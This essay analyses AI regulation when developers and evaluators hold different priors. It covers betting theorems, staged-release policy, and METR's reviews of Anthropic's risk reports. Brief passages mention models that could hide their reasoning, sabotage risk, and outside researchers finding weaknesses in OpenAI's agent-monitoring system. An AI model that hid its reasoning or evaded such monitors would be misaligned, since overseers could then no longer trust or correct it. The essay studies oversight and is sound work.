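*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites a 2026 working paper by Karger and colleagues that documents substantial disagreement among experts and the public about AI's economic effects. It also contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who dismiss such fears as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and their disagreement counts against the idea that people trained in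 the same field should share a prior.

### Bets between people with different priors

Rational parties with a common prior have no reason to bet against each other based on private information alone, but parties with different priors can have one. In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) asks what the parties would have to know for a bet to be impossible whatever their priors. He counts a bet as possible if the two sides' exact estimates of the claim's value are common knowledge and differ.

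Galanis calls his condition threshold verifiability. It holds if, among the states that common knowledge leaves open, there is one where a party would know that the claim is worth more than some amount, and another where the same party would know that it is worth less than that amount. That party's estimate must then differ between the two states, whatever its prior, so the estimate cannot be common knowledge. The condition also holds if everyone already knows what the claim is worth. Galanis proves that if the condition fails and the claim pays a different amount in every state, some priors make a bet possible.

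A claim that pays 1 if a model is dangerous and 0 if it is safe has only two values, so this second half of the theorem does not cover it, but similar reasoning works. If one side would be certain whether the model is dangerous in some possible state, its estimate would be 0% or 100% in that state and something else in another, so that estimate could not be common knowledge. If neither side could ever be certain, there are priors under which the developer's estimate is always 10% and the evaluator's is always 40%, and they can bet.

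Galanis applies a similar idea to catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return, but investors lose their money if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. He argues that companies can sell these bonds only because everyone knows that no scientist can predict the hurricane with certainty. By this argument, a bond against an AI disaster would be hard to sell if investors thought an insider might know for certain that the disaster was coming.

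Two sides with different priors can keep disagreeing even when combining what they know would settle the question. In the earlier example with two safeguards, the developer knows which one is off and the evaluator knows which one must be off for an attack to work. Suppose the developer's prior makes a match one-third likely and the evaluator's makes it two-thirds likely, whichever safeguard each has learned about. Both estimates are common knowledge, so the two sides can bet at even odds, and each expects to win. Galanis gives a numerical example with this structure.

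His theorem also allows some bets that most people would call trade. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous and has a test that finds a working attack on half of all dangerous models and on no safe ones. If the test finds an attack, the evaluator is certain the model is dangerous. If not, its estimate falls to 11%. The developer starts at 2% and has no test. At a price of 0.05 for a claim that pays 1 if the model is dangerous, the evaluator would buy after either result and the developer would always sell. Both sides' willingness to trade is common knowledge, even though the evaluator's exact estimate is not.

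If the evaluator then announces 11%, the theorem no longer applies, because everyone now knows that the test found no attack and nobody can be certain of danger. The developer moves to 1%, the evaluator stays at 11%, and both figures are common knowledge. Galanis notes that his condition guarantees eventual agreement only if it still holds after the announcements stop changing anyone's mind.

### An optimistic developer and a cautious regulator

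Guerreiro and colleagues study what a regulator should do when it cannot persuade the developer and does not know exactly what the developer believes. The setup in their May 2026 preprint has one developer, many households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell access to its AI model to everyone or to a limited group. In the second, after seeing what happened, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the model.

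Each user benefits from the model but also exposes every household to harm, for example through fraud or political polarisation. The total harm is proportional to the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, and the developer is at least as optimistic about it as the regulator. The paper calls these beliefs "dogmatic" because neither side revises its view on hearing the other's.

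Suppose there are 99 households and access is worth 10 to each user, after subtracting any harm the user expects to suffer from using the model. The developer bears as much harm as one household. Each user therefore harms 100 parties, and release benefits society only if the expected harm to each of them is no more than

10 / (99 + 1) = 0.1.

The developer can charge users the full 10, but this only transfers money, so it does not affect the cut-off. Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm to itself and releases the model if it expects that harm to be less than 10, which is a hundred times society's cut-off.

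The classic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which makes the developer pay for the harm its model does to other people. It works perfectly if the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs, because the developer's expected profit then equals the net gain to society, and the developer stops at 0.1.

The same tax fails when the two sides have different beliefs. Suppose the developer expects half as much harm as the regulator does. It releases the model whenever its own estimate is below 0.1, which means whenever the regulator's is below 0.2. If the regulator's estimate is 0.15, the regulator expects 15 units of harm per user and a net loss of 5 to society, but the developer expects 7.5 units of harm and a profit of 2.5, so it releases the model.

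Charging the developer about twice the actual damage would bring its cut-off back to 0.1, but the regulator could choose that multiple only if it knew how optimistic the developer was. A developer that expected no harm would expect never to pay, so no multiple would deter it.

### How limited release helps

Releasing the model to a few households first can show whether it is safe enough for everyone. Suppose the harm is either 0.02 or 0.58, and the regulator considers these equally likely, so it expects 0.30. A release to 20 households is certain to reveal which figure is right. A release to 5 still has a 50% chance, because in this framework the first few users are the most informative.

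On the regulator's estimate, society loses 100 × 0.30 − 10 = 20 for each household in the test. If the test shows that the harm is 0.02, society can release the model to all 99 households in the second period and gain 8 from each, or 792. A test with 5 households has a loss of 100 and a one-in-four chance of leading to this gain, so it is worth 198 − 100 = 98 on average. Five households is also close to the best size for the test. A test with 20 households would be worth −4.

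The table gives the result for several arrangements, with both periods counting equally.

| Arrangement | Households with access in the first period | Value to society on the regulator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| No regulation | 99 | −3,960 |
| Full liability, developer has the regulator's beliefs | 5 | 98 |
| Full liability, developer expects half the harm | 20 | −4 |
| Liability capped at revenue, developer has the regulator's beliefs | 99 | −1,584 |
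| Limited release, then approval | 5 | 98 |

The optimistic developer runs too large a test because it expects the test to go well and to do little damage per household. The cap on liability does much more harm, even when the two sides agree about the risk. If the developer never has to pay more than it earns, it profits from releasing the model to everyone at once.

### Why the developer would feign pessimism

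The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using the regulator's own estimate of the harm. The developer's opinion of how much damage each user does would then hardly matter. But an optimistic developer would still expect more from the second period than the regulator does, and in the example it would choose a test with about 12 households instead of 5.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that an extra charge can correct this. The more optimistic the developer is, the more it has to pay. For a test with 5 households, the charge would be about 106, more than twice the 50 that the households pay for access.

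To set this charge, the regulator has to know what the developer believes. If it asks, the developer can avoid the charge by claiming to be as pessimistic as the regulator, and then run the larger test anyway. This reverses the usual problem with self-reported risk, where a company that wants approval plays down the danger.

If the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs and must set a single tax rate per user in the first period, it can do no better than a rate that suits the average developer. More optimistic developers will still run larger tests. A tax that took all of a developer's revenue unless it tested with exactly 5 households would work, but it would be equivalent to a rule requiring 5 households, enforced by a very large fine.

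### Approval in two stages

The paper's solution is to regulate the number of users directly. In the first period, the regulator allows full release if it expects harm of no more than 0.1, and otherwise limits the release to the best test size, which is 5 households in this example. In the second period, after seeing the results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

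This achieves the social optimum without any information about the developer's beliefs. The developer wants at least as many users as the regulator does, so it always uses its full allowance. The regulator only needs to know its own estimate of the harm, the value of the model to users and how informative a test of each size would be, though these are hard to find out in practice.

The scheme also works when users overlook harm to themselves, such as losing skills by relying too much on a chatbot. Suppose each user thinks access is worth 12, but harm they don't notice reduces its value to 10. The developer can charge 12, so even if it has the regulator's beliefs and pays for all harm to other people, it will release the model up to an expected harm of 0.12 instead of 0.1. An approval rule can keep the limit at 0.1.

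Guerreiro and colleagues have not always favoured this solution. In the first version of their paper (2023), they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the optimum when tests were cheap. In a later revision, they recommended testing and approval but wrote that this "doesn't guarantee efficient use of resources". In the March 2025 version, they claim that two-stage approval achieves the optimum. These changes are a reason for caution about the exact ranking of policies, which seems to depend on how one sets up the problem.

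### Whose beliefs count

The optimum in the 2026 paper is the best outcome under the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's beliefs are right, the ranking in the example changes. A developer that expects half as much harm as the regulator does thinks there is only a 23% chance that the harm will be 0.58. Under those beliefs, two-stage approval is worth 279 to society, and full liability is worth 508 because the larger test is more likely to lead to a full release.

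Guerreiro and colleagues take this way of judging welfare from earlier economists. A regulator also has to act on some estimate. Their paper shows how a regulator can get the result it wants from a developer that disagrees with it, but it does not show that regulators forecast better than developers.

The paper also assumes that the developer's optimism contains no information. In the two-test example, an evaluator that dismissed the developer's 2.7% as optimism would ignore a green result. Guerreiro and colleagues say they are not concerned with extracting hidden information from the developer, and that both sides learn something neither knew from the tests in their framework. Real disagreements probably come from both private evidence and different priors. A regulator could therefore require the developer to disclose its evidence first, then use its own updated beliefs to set the size of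 the limited release.

Liability has an advantage when developers know more, because it lets them act on that knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues concede that it performs well when developers have substantially better information, disagreement is limited and the authorities can enforce payment for damage. Approval becomes more attractive when beliefs differ widely, when companies cannot pay for the worst harm, or when nobody can trace harm to a particular model. AI developers have better information about their own models, but the other conditions for liability look doubtful for catastrophic risks.

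The preprint suggests that this helps explain why Europe has moved towards testing and restrictions while the United States has relied more on liability after harm occurs. Its description of the United States became less accurate a month after it appeared, when the government restricted access to Fable 5.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

In the two-stage scheme, the regulator can order a withdrawal, which stops the harm. This is realistic if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

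Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case with no second period. In that case, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm is no more than 0.1 and forbids it otherwise. In the example, it would forbid the release, and society would lose the 98 it could have gained from a test.

This may be too pessimistic if the developer can still decide later whether to expand the release. Suppose the households in the test keep the model permanently, but nobody else gets it without approval. A test with 5 households is worth −12, because they continue to cause harm in the second period, while a test with one household is worth 48. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to run smaller tests, but only sometimes a reason not to test at all.

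Small tests are safe in this framework because harm is assumed to be proportional to the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for misinformation or widespread minor fraud, but much less so for biological weapons, where one user could do most of the damage and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would deliberately limit a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues interpret this as the kind of test their theory predicts, meant to provide information about risks before a wider release.

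In their framework, though, an unregulated developer limits a release only if it expects the harm to itself to exceed what it can charge. In the numerical example, it would have to expect a hundred times as much harm as society should accept. If Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the risks, it either expected to bear far more of the harm than one household would, perhaps through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, or cared about harm to other people. It may also have wanted to give people who defend computer systems time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The release shows that a company will sometimes limit a release voluntarily, but it does not confirm the theory's explanation.

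Anthropic's release resembled the first stage of the two-stage scheme, but without a regulator. Anthropic chose to limit access, and no American law required it to get approval before expanding that access. In the theory, the regulator needs control of the second stage because the two sides can still disagree after the test. In the example, if the test revealed a harm of 0.58, the regulator would withdraw the model, while an unregulated developer would release it to all 99 households.

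A restricted release may also reveal little about misuse if the developer chooses users it trusts. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would use a model to attack computer systems. Even a random group of 100 users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a carefully selected group would have a smaller chance. The users could still discover what the model can do, especially if they were experts who tried to make it do harm. But a trial without misuse would be weak evidence about what criminals would do with the model, so a developer and a regulator with different priors could still disagree almost as much as before.

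## What published reviews show

A few published reviews compare a developer's view of a model's risk with an outside evaluator's. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published one about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this.

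### A survey of 16 people

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this answer fits any risk from 0% to 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

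Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three had answered that the model was likely to reach this level and two that it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

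Contacting only these five could bias the result even if nobody pressured them. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, for instance by imagining a harder threshold, and might have given a more worrying answer after a conversation. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, it could correct only the mistakes that made the result look more worrying.

Anthropic's report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR privately that one participant had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". More accurately, 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after Anthropic contacted them, and one gave no direct answer. The missing answer hardly changes how much weight the survey deserves, but readers could not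 have learned of it from the public report.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. Its title named the danger level that the survey was meant to help rule in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted, based on its earlier trials with programmers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects productivity.

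### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the reasons

METR graded the reasoning behind each of Anthropic's main claims and separately stated whether it agreed with the claim. The table shows four of these claims.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's grade for the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
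| Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was not convinced that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. A model without that ability could still speed up research dramatically. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, AI progress might accelerate enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had in mind.

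Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR did not investigate the claim in depth because it lacks expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

METR's agreement relied heavily on evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used the model. This lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but METR still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

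Aumann's theorem concerns only the parties' final estimates, so one party can reject the other's reasons without contradicting the theorem. But the reasons matter for working out what the combined evidence shows. In the two-test example, two parties who each put the risk at 2.7% after separate green results should both lower their estimates to 0.7% when they compare results. The agreement between Anthropic and METR does not justify a similar reduction, because METR thought the survey showed little about the risk, and both had access to the public record.

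The reasons also matter for the next model. METR noted that neither its own review nor Anthropic's report applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. If Anthropic relied on a similar survey before releasing a new model, nobody would have evidence from months of public use to make up for the survey's weaknesses.

METR and Anthropic agree only loosely even on the conclusion, because METR gives no number for "very low". METR may mean 1% while Anthropic means 0.01%, and a party's risk threshold for a catastrophe could easily fall between the two.

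### Evidence from after the release

METR's review could not have influenced the decision to release Opus 4.6, because customers had been using the model for about a month when the review began. METR's conclusion also depended partly on what had happened since the release.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before release, and opposes releasing any model whose risk is above 5%. A dangerous model would show signs of danger within a few months 80% of the time, and a safe one never would. If those months pass without any signs, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2.2%. The evaluator would have opposed the release but would later agree that the risk was low. That later agreement would not mean that the developer had been right to release the model on the evidence it had at the time.

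A gatekeeper cannot wait for this kind of evidence, because by then the public would already have been exposed to the danger. It could instead use tests like METR's, which do not require a public release, and it could learn something from a release to a few customers.

METR (2026) had made a similar point in March about a separate Anthropic report on the same model, Opus 4.6. It wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

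### What Anthropic could block

Anthropic shared non-public material with a small METR team on 6 March, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April.

The original version assesses Anthropic's report as it stood on that date. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections, so it drops the complaint about the missing answer and another that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question. Its main text reports no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR published both versions and recommended the original, which lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong before METR pointed it out.

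Anthropic could remove sensitive information before publication, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic removed nothing, but it also had a general right to veto the whole review. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. A veto is less useful when people know that a review is under way, because they will notice if it never appears and can treat the silence as bad news, as in the unravelling argument.

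### What a favourable review is worth

A favourable review can still be informative when the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one, because that power does not change how likely a dangerous or a safe model is to get a favourable review. Suppose a model has a 10% prior probability of being dangerous, and a reviewer is as accurate as either test in the two-test example. A reader who sees an honest favourable review should then put the risk at 2.7%, the same as after a green test.

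The veto also lets a developer commission three independent reviews and publish only a favourable one. A dangerous model would then have a 49% chance of receiving at least one favourable review, so the published review would be much weaker evidence of safety. The reviewer might also soften its verdict to avoid a veto. The table assumes that such a reviewer turns half of its unfavourable verdicts into favourable ones.

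| What the reader knows | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| One honest review, favourable | 2.7% |
| Three honest reviews, of which the developer published one favourable one | 5.2% |
| One favourable review by a reviewer who softens half of its unfavourable verdicts | 6.9% |
| The developer blocked the only review because it was unfavourable | 30.8% |

A reader with a threshold of 5% would accept the model only in the first case. Readers therefore need to know what the published review concludes, how many reviews the developer commissioned, and whether the reviewer had reason to fear a veto.

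Anthropic did not use its veto to block METR's criticism that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk, so this case cannot show what Anthropic would have done with a review that called the model dangerous. Readers also cannot tell whether METR would have written more harshly if Anthropic had had no veto. METR stated that Anthropic made no redactions, but METR might have decided to leave things out itself.

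### Other reviews and a warning

METR also agreed with Anthropic in two earlier reviews of the risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that this risk was low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, although it found several of the supporting claims weak.

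Anthropic's control over publication varied. In the March review, it again had a general veto, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR's October review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), describes an informal understanding that Anthropic would check it only for leaks of confidential information. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says the process did not affect its conclusions or tone.

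Three agreements in three published reviews are weak evidence about the effect of a veto. Suppose METR would honestly agree with Anthropic 90% of the time. Without a veto, there would be a 73% chance that all three reviews agreed. If Anthropic blocked every disagreement, all published reviews would agree.

In 2025, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, advised against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. This is a disagreement about deployment itself, which METR's reviews do not address. But it does not show that Apollo would have opposed the later version that Anthropic released.

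These cases are a very small and unrepresentative sample. The three METR reviews involve one evaluator and one developer, which had volunteered for review and had already concluded that the risk was low. All the models were on the market when METR finished its work. If a developer had found a model too dangerous to release, it might never have written a report arguing that the model was safe, and METR would have had nothing to review. METR has continued to review Anthropic's risk reports and lists two reviews, from October and November 2026, of sections of the August report. But more reviews of the same company would not show how other developers respond to criticism.

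### Secrets on both sides

Confidentiality agreements like METR's are meant mainly to protect the developer. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to accessible only to a restricted group within the organisation. But Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation needs to protect both sides' private information, and that current methods often neglect the evaluator's.

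A privacy problem arises when one side needs information that the other wants to keep private. If this is true in both directions, the problem is mutual. For example, an evaluator may want a version of the model without safeguards to find out the most it can do, while the developer fears that this version could leak. If the evaluator then reports an alarming result, the developer may want to see the test questions to check the result and fix the model. The evaluator may refuse because the developer could train future models on those questions.

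When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's online service, its questions are hard to keep secret because the developer can record them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Its organisers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept a more secret set in reserve.

Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they have tested. A developer could give the evaluator a cautious version and sell customers a more capable one. The developer may not want to describe its versions in detail, since that could reveal how it built them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest labelling each version with an arbitrary code, which would let the evaluator check that two versions are the same without learning anything else about them. They also discuss cryptography and special hardware as ways to let each side use the other's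 information without seeing all of it.

Even if the developer and the evaluator solve the problem of private information between them, the public still doesn't have the evidence. A government or customer reading the evaluator's report must decide how much to trust a conclusion it cannot fully check.

### Public conclusions from private evidence

Buck Shlegeris distinguishes assessments based on evidence readers can see from those in which an evaluator studies private evidence and reports only its conclusion. He calls the second kind "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean this as a criticism and expects to change the term. By his test, an assessment is of this kind if its conclusion depends on facts the report does not state.

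A reviewer can report a specific private fact without asking readers to trust its judgement of evidence they have not seen. For example, readers only have to trust that METR is telling the truth when it writes that one of the 16 staff never directly answered the question. They have to trust its judgement as well when it writes that private information from Anthropic made the risk seem lower.

Anthropic defends giving evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

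In the two-test example, each party could work out the other's evidence from the other's probability. A verdict such as "the risk is very low" is much less useful, because readers do not know what the evaluator believed before it saw the private evidence or how much that evidence changed its view. An evaluator could state how much of its conclusion depends on material that readers cannot see. In its March review, for example, METR said that the redacted information had not had a large influence on its conclusions. METR likewise says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

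Private access also allows an evaluator to question the developer's claims. During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its models. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the models to hide what they were doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

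METR had limited ability to check what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it wrote the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into its newer models.

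Readers can have to take a lot on trust. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what was driving the acceleration could show competitors how to go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge whether METR measured the acceleration correctly.

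Shlegeris also notes that when assessments make companies easy to compare, they put more pressure on the worst companies but give companies more reason to withhold private information. He describes METR's report on the four developers as deliberately very hard to use for comparisons.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As part of this plan, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This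 is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary.

Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

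Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the information. These terms are clearly better than those of the May review. METR no longer has to fear that a harsh verdict will go unpublished, and readers would know from a public dispute over a redaction that something might be missing. But SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, is at the first level and needs approval to publish.

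Employee-like access lets the evaluator see more of the developer's secrets, but it does not solve the mutual privacy problem, because working in the developer's offices and on its hardware may make it harder for the evaluator to keep its own methods private.

Anthropic also still chooses its evaluators. The first one it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, which creates the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old pollution audit system. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

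OpenAI's plans were less advanced in October. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. OpenAI did give outsiders some access during this period. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

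In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development.

The terms Reuters describes cover what evaluators may see and publish, but don't let them block a release. If METR's staff concluded before a launch that a model was too dangerous, Anthropic could still release it. The staff could publish their findings, which might alarm customers or prompt the government to act.
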